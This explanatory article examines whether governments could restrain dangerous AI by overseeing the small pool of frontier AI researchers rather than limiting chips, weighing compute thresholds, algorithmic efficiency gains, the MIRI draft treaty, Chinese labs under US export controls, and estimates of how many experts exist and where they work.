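# Overseeing AI experts instead of computing power

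## How limits on chips restrain AI, and how efficient training undoes them

Overseeing AI experts is a proposed way of restraining dangerous artificial intelligence. A government would keep track of the people able to build the most capable AI systems, and might vet them, restrict what they share or pay them to do other work. Most current plans instead limit how much computing power a developer may use for one model, or who may buy the chips. Interest in overseeing people comes largely from the concern that limits on chips would no longer work if a small group could one day build general AI, meaning a system able to do most of the intellectual work people can do, on a handful of ordinary chips.

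### Why chips are the usual target

Developers train a modern AI model by having a computer run through huge amounts of data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. An H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), though a cluster of only a few can run the finished model.

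Regulators find compute easier to control than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so inspectors can detect them; governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and regulators can count the operations used in training, which gives a rough measure of how capable a model will be.

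The supply chain also makes chips easier to control. A few factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for special memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. This makes chips a chokepoint, an input so necessary, scarce and visible that whoever controls it can control the activity that depends on it. The United States used this chokepoint in October 2022 and October 2023, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Barnett expects the concentration to last for some time, since new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. Finding chips that have already been sold is harder, and smuggled chips may leave no records.

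### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a training run triggers legal duties or becomes illegal. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and developers who exceed it must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Developers supply the figures that such rules rely on, and Ansari points out that no government has yet built an independent technical means of checking them.

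The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, proposes a much stricter scheme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves training below 10^22 unrestricted. The ban would prohibit repeating the training of some existing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10^24.

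To make the limits enforceable, the draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, 10^24 in about two years and 10^26 in about two centuries. A cheater with a permitted cluster could break the lower limit quite easily, but breaking the upper one would take much longer. Several such clusters working together would be faster, which is why Barnett counts progress in distributed training among the threats to the scheme.

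### How fast training gets cheaper

Those numbers hold only while a given amount of training produces the same ability, and it produces more every year. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as part of it.

If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, the time for a requirement to drop from *A* to *B* is log(*A*/*B*) divided by log *r*. Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today:

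| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If a government began negotiating a treaty today, the treaty might still be useful for several years at the slow rate, but it could be obsolete before ratification at the fast rate.

The outer rates are the ends of the range that Barnett collects from earlier research. Several estimates are near the bottom. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three: a halving of required compute every eight months, "~4x/year" and around threefold a year. The top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which concerns how quickly later developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. That is the relevant rate for a threshold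 meant to keep a known capability out of reach, but the estimate is shaky. Taking the median of the same data gives 16-fold, and the author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Across that interval, required compute would take between ten months and six and a half years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24. The result may also be inflated if later models do well partly because developers tuned them to the tests.

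The table should also be read with caution because it assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, and many do not. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's gains in the main stage of training came from innovations whose benefit grows with compute. Most of the innovations tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale and totaled less than tenfold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design change might save 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and make training four times as efficient at 10^25.

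Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency gains directly in small training runs. They combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of a little under twofold a year. The experiment used fairly easy tests and left out later stages of training, so it probably misses some progress. Still, it suggests that someone with a few chips gains less from published advances than the headline rates imply.

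Limits on chips may also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With those exponents, a tenfold cut in research compute with no change in labour would slow progress to about 35% of its previous pace. The exponents are rough, and the calculation doesn't cover ideas that need hardly any testing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependent gains are moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress will fail if compute stays unlimited, which bears on any plan to oversee researchers.

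### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess how much frontier models need. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the later stages of training, and called the news bad for agreements that rely on compute verification.

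Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a rule that relies only on a 10^26 threshold may miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 instead since June. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, though he still called compute an important foundation of AI research.

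The disclosure does not mean that a small group could train a frontier model. "Less than 10^26" is an upper limit, and a training run near it would still take 10,000 H100s almost four months at full speed. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. He added that the harm to verification depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

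### The case that a small team could do it

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI (AI built on learning principles like those of the brain), thinks the numbers above badly understate the problem. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become general AI by his standard, and that a different and far more efficient method has yet to be discovered. His evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Nobody yet knows how the brain's main learning system, the cortex, works.

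The estimate of compute comes from an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). Byrnes starts with about 10^14 synapses, the connections between brain cells, each passing between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. He allows one arithmetic operation per signal, which gives a cautious upper bound of 10^14 operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale at the time, could do 8.3 × 10^13. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer could run a human-level system at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years refining the method.

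Training a language model takes far more compute than running it, but raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the brain activity of one year's work as an engineer. If brain-like AI has a similar ratio, cheap hardware could train it as well as run it. By 2025 Byrnes was guessing that training it would take a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest language models of 2022. Using GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP as his reference, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

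That figure is a problem for the MIRI draft because it is just above the level at which a developer must ask for approval and only one-fiftieth of the level the draft bans. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which anyone could legally own without inspection. At full speed, they could finish the training in about three weeks. He also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it, and knowing the location of every large data centre would help only slightly.

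Much of this is admitted guesswork, and critics have attacked several parts of it. A critic commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argued that graphics chips handle circuits with sparse, scattered signals very differently from brains. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts thirty years of human learning at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, with a similar volume of memory traffic, which current chips handle far more slowly than arithmetic. It predicts that general AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism Byrnes reports, expects training to take around 1,000 graphics chips because of memory. A company could easily afford a cluster of that size, but it would be about sixty times the MIRI cap, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it.

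Another objection, from a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, is that any new method will first appear in a clumsy form that needs far more compute than the final one. Someone with a large cluster would then get useful results from it well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, probably more than a year before. Byrnes had answered a version of this in 2023. He argued that people run many more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or university group might find the method and push it to human level with the machines it has.

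The second objection seems stronger, since language models followed that path from clumsy to efficient. But a warning period of about a year is short by the standards of treaties. Byrnes's conclusion also doesn't depend on his exact numbers, since the training run would still fall below the MIRI ban's threshold if he were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Whether the largest developers keep their lead

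More efficient training methods help large developers as well as small ones. Suppose one company can use 10^27 FLOP and a small group 10^23. A tenfold gain in efficiency helps both, and the company still has 10,000 times as much compute. If the gains grow with scale, its advantage widens. On this view, regulators may still be able to govern the most capable systems even if a fixed compute threshold fails, because those systems will still come from a few owners of very large clusters, whom regulators can find.

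How a threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. Training runs have been growing, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Raising a threshold as runs grow keeps the rules on the biggest developers. Anthropic's advice to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 makes sense if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of ability.

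The large developers' lead offers little protection if weaker AIs are still dangerous. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that can do original science well enough to design and release a new pandemic. A stronger system in a company's data centre would prevent this only if its owners used it for defence and defence were possible. He doubts both, and compares the situation to the failure of capable institutions to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

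A lead in compute does give governments time to prepare. With the 10,000-fold gap above, and no change in either side's compute, the small group would reach a given capability 8.4 years after the company if training efficiency improves threefold a year, and 2.2 years after it if efficiency improves sixtyfold a year. Under a treaty like MIRI's, though, no one is supposed to build the dangerous system first, so no one would have it to help with the defence. Barnett warns that if someone did build it, other states could hardly verify that every copy was gone.

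To keep a given capability out of reach, limits on chips have to fall as fast as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 16 H100s would have to shrink to less than a single chip within three years. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous as methods improve, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

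## Can people be a chokepoint in the way chips are?

A ban on research works only if governments can control what researchers do. Overseeing experts instead of chips takes this further and relies on people alone. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Limits on chips will stop preventing dangerous training.
2. The people able to do that training are few, and governments can identify them.
3. Nobody else can gain their skill quickly, whether from publications, by training as a newcomer or by using AI systems.
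4. Governments can watch these people, keep them where they are or move them to other work at a bearable cost, and without driving them away.

If all four are true, oversight of people can do the work that chip control does now.

It is hard for chip limits to fail while the number of people who need overseeing stays small. Chip limits fail when training takes little computing power, and that becomes true for everyone when good methods spread, which also lets more people use them. In Byrnes's scenario, a small group might discover brain-like AI, but tens of thousands of groups could build it once the method was known. Overseers would have to reach the discoverers before they published, when nobody would yet know who they were. The discoverers might not even work for a frontier company. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) counts rogue academics among the people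 who might break a research ban, and expects them to advance slowly or through a new kind of AI, if at all.

### People compared with chips

The 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates chips and the other inputs to AI on four properties that make an input governable. One is excludability, which means that an input's owner can keep others from using it.

| Property | Chips | Researchers | Algorithms | Data |
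|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Few suppliers | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Researchers score below chips on every property that makes an input a chokepoint. But for anyone who expects chip control to fail, the remaining options are researchers, algorithms and data, and researchers compare fairly well with the other two. They are easier to detect than either, and access to them is easier to restrict than access to algorithms.

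A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A researcher with a new idea needs no unusual amount of power, but does have an employer, colleagues and often publications. Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, writes that China is developing a platform, Supermind, to track millions of technology specialists and AI scientists worldwide. Barnett thinks there are so few top researchers that a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Jobs, colleagues and publications are good evidence of who has the skill, but much weaker evidence of what someone is working on at home.

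Expertise is harder to restrict than computing power. A chip has a fixed capacity, so work for one user leaves less for another, but researchers can teach a method to ten students and still know it themselves. The owner of a chip can unplug it, and a cloud company can end a customer's access at once, but researchers keep what they know after an employer dismisses them. Rehman gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology. The United States deported him in 1955 after false accusations of espionage, a decision that Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the US Navy, later called "the stupidest thing this country ever did." Qian went on to found China's ballistic missile and space programmes.

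Unlike training compute, skill has no unit that a law could use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers citation counts, which give some indication of a scientist's future output but vary between fields and favour older researchers. Regulators would have to use something cruder, such as a person's employer or job title. The choice matters because Scher and colleagues' counts of people range from hundreds to tens of millions, depending on whom they include.

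The supply of researchers is also less concentrated than the supply of chips. Rehman estimates that Chinese universities produce about 50% of the world's top AI researchers and American universities about 18%. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover most top researchers, but no single institution could cut off that supply.

People also have rights. The hardware paper argues that privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit what governments can do to control talent. It allows for exceptions, some contentious, such as research funding and visa decisions.

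People can change their minds, which makes them less predictable than chips but sometimes helps a regulator. A researcher who passed a background check may later join a secret project. Members of such a project may also report it, and Scher ranks whistleblowers among the most useful means of finding covert work. Protests by Google employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence contract. Most people also obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would reduce frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

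### Replacing chip control, protecting it, or weakening a rival

Writers who stress the importance of AI experts often have different policies in mind. The most ambitious policy would replace chip controls with oversight of people once training is cheap. This requires all four premises to hold almost without exception, because a single group that escaped notice could build the dangerous system.

Some people who expect chip control to end look to something other than oversight of experts to replace it. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, discusses a future in which home computers could do training that once took a supercomputer. Heim, a compute governance researcher, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, hoped that governments would continue to have better AI than criminals and use it for defence. The introduction to the interview calls this prospect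 "more terrifying than reassuring."

MIRI proposes research restrictions as a complement to chip control. The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps a cap on training compute and bans research that could make the cap useless by producing better methods. Methods can improve suddenly as well as gradually. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result about 7.2-fold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could come with little warning.

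The cap on chips can't prevent this research by itself. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Using oversight of researchers to protect chip controls is a more modest aim than using it to replace them. The case for it doesn't depend on chip limits failing, and it can tolerate some gaps, since missing a few researchers would usually make methods improve only a little faster. If research effort fell as far as Scher guesses, Greenblatt's formula for the effect of labour and compute implies that progress would slow to between 8% and 28% of its former pace, even with no cut in research compute. Required compute would then take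 about 15 to 53 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, instead of the 4.2 years it takes at a threefold yearly gain.

Both the guess and the formula are rough, but the result suggests that even an imperfect research ban could extend the useful life of a compute threshold by a decade or more. A ban would do less against a sudden breakthrough. Scher and colleagues would let their ban cover brain-inspired AI if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to work on such alternatives. Their draft relies on intelligence gathering and whistleblowers to find these researchers. The calculation also assumes that humans do the research. Scher writes that most AI research today needs both human experts and compute, but would need only compute once AI systems could do the experts' work. Overseeing people would then matter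 less than it does now, and controlling chips would matter more.

Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, treats experts as an asset that the United States should keep and deny to China. He considers export controls on chips critical but calls the management of AI talent "far more consequential." He would support a ban on US citizens working for Chinese AI companies, and he wants green cards for all foreign students who earn a science or engineering doctorate at an accredited American university. He thinks the United States might even have to reconsider methods such as its wartime plot against the German physicist Werner Heisenberg if an adversary were clearly ahead in developing general AI.

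Rehman's evidence is mostly historical. After the Second World War, the United States brought in more than 1,600 specialists from Nazi Germany, who helped to advance its rocket and space programmes. This is good evidence that experts can carry a technology from one country to another, but not that they matter more than equipment. The Heisenberg case is weak support for targeting individuals. In December 1944 an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol and orders to shoot him if he hinted that Germany's bomb project had succeeded. Berg heard no such hint and did not shoot, and the Allies later learned that Germany was far from building a bomb.

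Drawing experts away from a rival can also fail for practical reasons. Rehman reports that over 100,000 IT specialists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most settled in Central Asia or in nearby countries such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because Western governments would not give them visas. Russia has since succeeded in luring specialists back with cheap mortgages and draft exemptions.

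Even when it succeeds, denial doesn't necessarily restrain AI. A researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco weakens one laboratory and strengthens another, and the dangerous system may arrive just as soon. Rehman's case therefore gives little support to the other two policies, which aim to stop anyone from building it. They differ in the premises they need as well:

| Premise | Substitute for chip control | Complement to chip control | Denial to a rival |
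|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips will fail | Yes | No, they must keep working | No |
| Experts are few and identifiable | Yes, nearly all of them worldwide | Yes, but some gaps are tolerable | Only those the rival needs |
| Their skill stays scarce | Yes, for as long as the danger lasts | Yes, especially against AI systems | Only long enough to keep a lead |
| Control is affordable and doesn't drive them away | Yes, in every relevant country | Yes, in the countries that join | Yes, in the state trying to keep them |

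### What Chinese laboratories reveal about staff and chips

Chinese AI companies offer a rough test of how much researchers and chips each matter, because they have strong staff but American export controls limit their access to the best chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The Beijing company Moonshot AI drew attention in July 2026 with its model Kimi K3. Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the model approached the performance of leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power.

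On its own, this suggests that good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. But Moonshot may have had other help. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. He also accused it of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Distillation seems to be common. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Kimi K3's results may therefore owe something to American chips and American researchers as well as to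 Moonshot's own staff.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In early November 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that Moonshot was looking for remote access to chips in Europe. American law did not then restrict such access. The company's need for chips was growing. Its next model, Kimi K4, would be significantly larger than K3, according to a report cited in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

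A US rule closed much of this route on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026). Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia the same week, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

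Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same report says another Chinese company, Z.AI, has delayed its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, its researchers have saved compute through better methods.

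Moonshot's forecast is the clearest sign in this evidence that chips still limit a company with capable researchers. If the forecast is right, the same staff with fewer chips would release major models at most half as often. But the forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete loss of overseas access. The report also doesn't say what share of Moonshot's computing power is abroad, so the forecast can't be used to estimate the effect of losing a given number of chips. Measuring the importance of researchers would require the opposite case, in which a laboratory kept its chips and lost its best staff.

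Moonshot's experience is even weaker evidence about a future in which training takes few chips, because it comes from models that need big clusters to train. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s could be enough for brain-like AI, Moonshot already has far more chips than it would need, and the remote-access rule would make no difference. Its progress would then depend on whether its researchers could find the method or learn it from someone who had.

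## How many people can build frontier AI, and where they work

Whether AI experts are few enough to oversee depends on what a person must be able to do to count as one.

In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (August 2025), the journalist Alex Heath asked David Luan how many people could plan and carry out the training of a frontier model. Luan then headed Amazon's AGI research lab and had earlier led research and engineering teams at OpenAI and the language-model work at Google. Scher and colleagues made several wider counts for their draft treaty.

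| Who counts | Estimate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to run a giant training effort | Under 150 | His own judgement |
| Those people plus other very valuable contributors | Under 1,000 | His own judgement |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
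| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Course enrolments and user accounts |

### What the counts measure

Luan's answer was "sub-150", plus about 500 others who would be extremely valuable if they worked alongside that core. He knows the field well, but he was guessing in an interview and named nobody. Scher and colleagues write that the group critical to frontier AI probably numbers in the hundreds, but they rely on the same interview, so theirs is not an independent estimate.

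Luan thinks the number is small because the work of training a large model is hard to divide. Programmers writing a word processor can split up the job, with one person handling the save function and another the display. In training a large model, each choice affects the others because all the work ends up in a single set of parameters. Extra people soon get in the way, so Luan would rather have ten of the best people than 100 average ones. If he is right, the core group may stay fairly small even as the industry grows.

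The estimate of 5,000 starts from the 2,708 names that companies published with their models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count, so Scher and colleagues rounded up generously.

A contributor list records who gets credit, and companies give credit differently. Google's list for Gemini is almost seven times as long as Moonshot's, but that is weak evidence that Gemini needed seven times as many irreplaceable people. The person who designed the training method and the person who checked one dataset may each get one line. Identifying the indispensable people would require knowing which people the company could have replaced, and how quickly. Adding up the lists also double-counts anyone who changed companies.

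In their update to *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) found 356 authors across seven DeepSeek papers, of whom only 31 appeared on all seven. That looks like a core team of roughly the size we would expect from Luan's account, but appearing on every paper mainly shows that someone has been at the company from the start. The 31 could not include anyone recruited last year, however brilliant.

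The figure for company staff is also out of date. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. Many of them must work in sales, law and other non-technical jobs, but if half do technical work, Anthropic alone employs half the number that Scher and colleagues estimated for all the top companies seven months earlier. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put Anthropic's headcount at 300 around the end of 2023, up from 85 at the start of that year, so the company has roughly tripled in size every year since. OpenAI had 770 employees when the article was published, about twice as many as that February.

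The widest groups are a poor guide to who could train a frontier model. Attending a conference requires only an interest in the field and money for travel. The count in the millions is based on figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online course in machine learning. Many of them probably never finished the course or haven't used the site in years.

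In his later paper on research bans, Scher gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter to frontier development, which is at least sixty times the size of Luan's core group. A government could keep a file on that many people, but following what each of them does is much harder.

### Where they work and where they came from

Leading AI researchers are concentrated in a few institutions and cities. *Voices of Innovation* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that 62% of the leading AI researchers in the United States worked at ten universities and companies. Google employed 38 of the 216 whose employer was clear. AI World names Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs, based on papers at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective in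 the field. Universities still matter. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington led two of the conference's three best papers, and Alibaba's Qwen team led the other.

CSET also produced the widely used figure that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) dates the figure to July 2023, when CSET published it, but the data are older. CSET's analysts took AI papers from 2010 to 2021 and listed the 100 US-based authors with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines the two. After removing duplicates, they had 217 people, whose careers they looked up in September 2022.

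The "foreign-educated" category is broad enough to include an American who took a master's degree in London. Fifty of the 217 came from China and 14 from India, the two largest groups. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or already retired, and about three-quarters had worked at universities while publishing. The most prolific averaged 75 papers a year, which suggests leading a large group more than running experiments. The 70% figure is therefore good evidence about the field's senior academics but weak evidence about the people training models in 2026. Just Security notes that companies don't publish their own figures.

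The *Global AI Talent Tracker* by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, samples a younger and more current group, researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their origin. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* repeated the analysis for the 2025 conference.

| NeurIPS conference | Started in China | Started in the US | Worked in the US | Worked in China |
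|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 47% | 18% | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 | 51% | 12% | – | – |

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* provide the 2022 figures for origin. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) provides the figures for workplace. According to The Economist, 2025 was the first year in which more papers had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe.

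Classifying researchers by where they took their first degree probably understates China's share. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core technical team for OpenAI's video model Sora, who grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley and so counts as American. The samples also leave out anyone whose employer keeps their work secret, which is a serious gap in estimating who can build frontier models.

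Just Security cites the tracker as finding that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. This is probably wrong, because the share in MacroPolo's 2019 sample was 56% and the trend since then has been towards staying in China. Just Security also says that 38% of researchers at recent conferences took their first degree in China, but KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 38% as the share of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 who had graduated from Chinese universities. The Economist's equivalent for 2025 is about 35%. Roughly a third of the leading researchers at American institutions therefore graduated from Chinese universities, and any rule based on nationality would affect a large part of the American AI workforce.

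Which country has the most AI researchers depends on how they are defined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. According to Digital Science, a research-data company cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Stanford counts developers as well as researchers in at least some of its figures, which may explain part of the difference.

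The table's workplace figures are the most useful for oversight. In 2022 the United States and China together employed 70% of the sampled authors, so an agreement between the two countries would have missed the other 30%. Some of the rest work at new, well-funded institutions. AI World singles out the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which opened in 2019.

### How quickly the list goes out of date

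NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, growth of about 23% a year. Doctorates are another common measure of new talent, and international students earned nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded over the past decade, according to the National Security Policy Center (2026). But degrees are a poor guide to who will be at the frontier. Luan says that some of the best people in the field started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics, quantitative finance or undergraduate research can quickly make a big difference. A government register compiled in 2026 could be missing some of the most important people by 2030.

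Experts also change employers often. Between 2020 and 2024, Luan went from OpenAI to Google, then to Adept, a start-up he co-founded, and then to Amazon with most of Adept's technical team. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. Contrary Research lists among them Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. Such moves cause more trouble for a regulator who watches companies than for one who watches people. Anthropic's founders, for example, were already prominent enough to appear on a list of OpenAI's senior researchers.

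Researchers move between countries less often than the publicity suggests. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. But even a low rate of departure can matter a great deal. Those who went back to China included Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded the AI company Moonshot in 2023.

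Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. MacroPolo found that 42% of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. If researchers stay in their home countries, each government can more easily keep track of its own experts but has less influence over those from other countries.

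Many DeepSeek researchers have studied or worked outside China, although DeepSeek is the usual example of a team that reached the frontier without foreign training, and Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes its engineers as "entirely educated in China." Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people on all seven papers belonged to that group. Eighty authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and these were the most cited. Most of them are now in China.

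Even so, more than half of DeepSeek's traceable staff had never studied or worked at a foreign institution. An American agency that relied on visa files, university records and contacts in Silicon Valley would have missed them until their names appeared on DeepSeek's papers. The Chinese government could have found them easily. DeepSeek's staffing is therefore a problem for any one country trying to oversee the world's experts alone, but much less of a problem for an agreement that includes China.

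### The discoverer who is on no list

The counts above cover people who work on today's methods. If general AI comes instead from the brain-like method that Byrnes expects, the person who discovers it may be a neuroscientist or someone working alone. That person might never have trained a large model, attended NeurIPS or appeared on a company's list of contributors.

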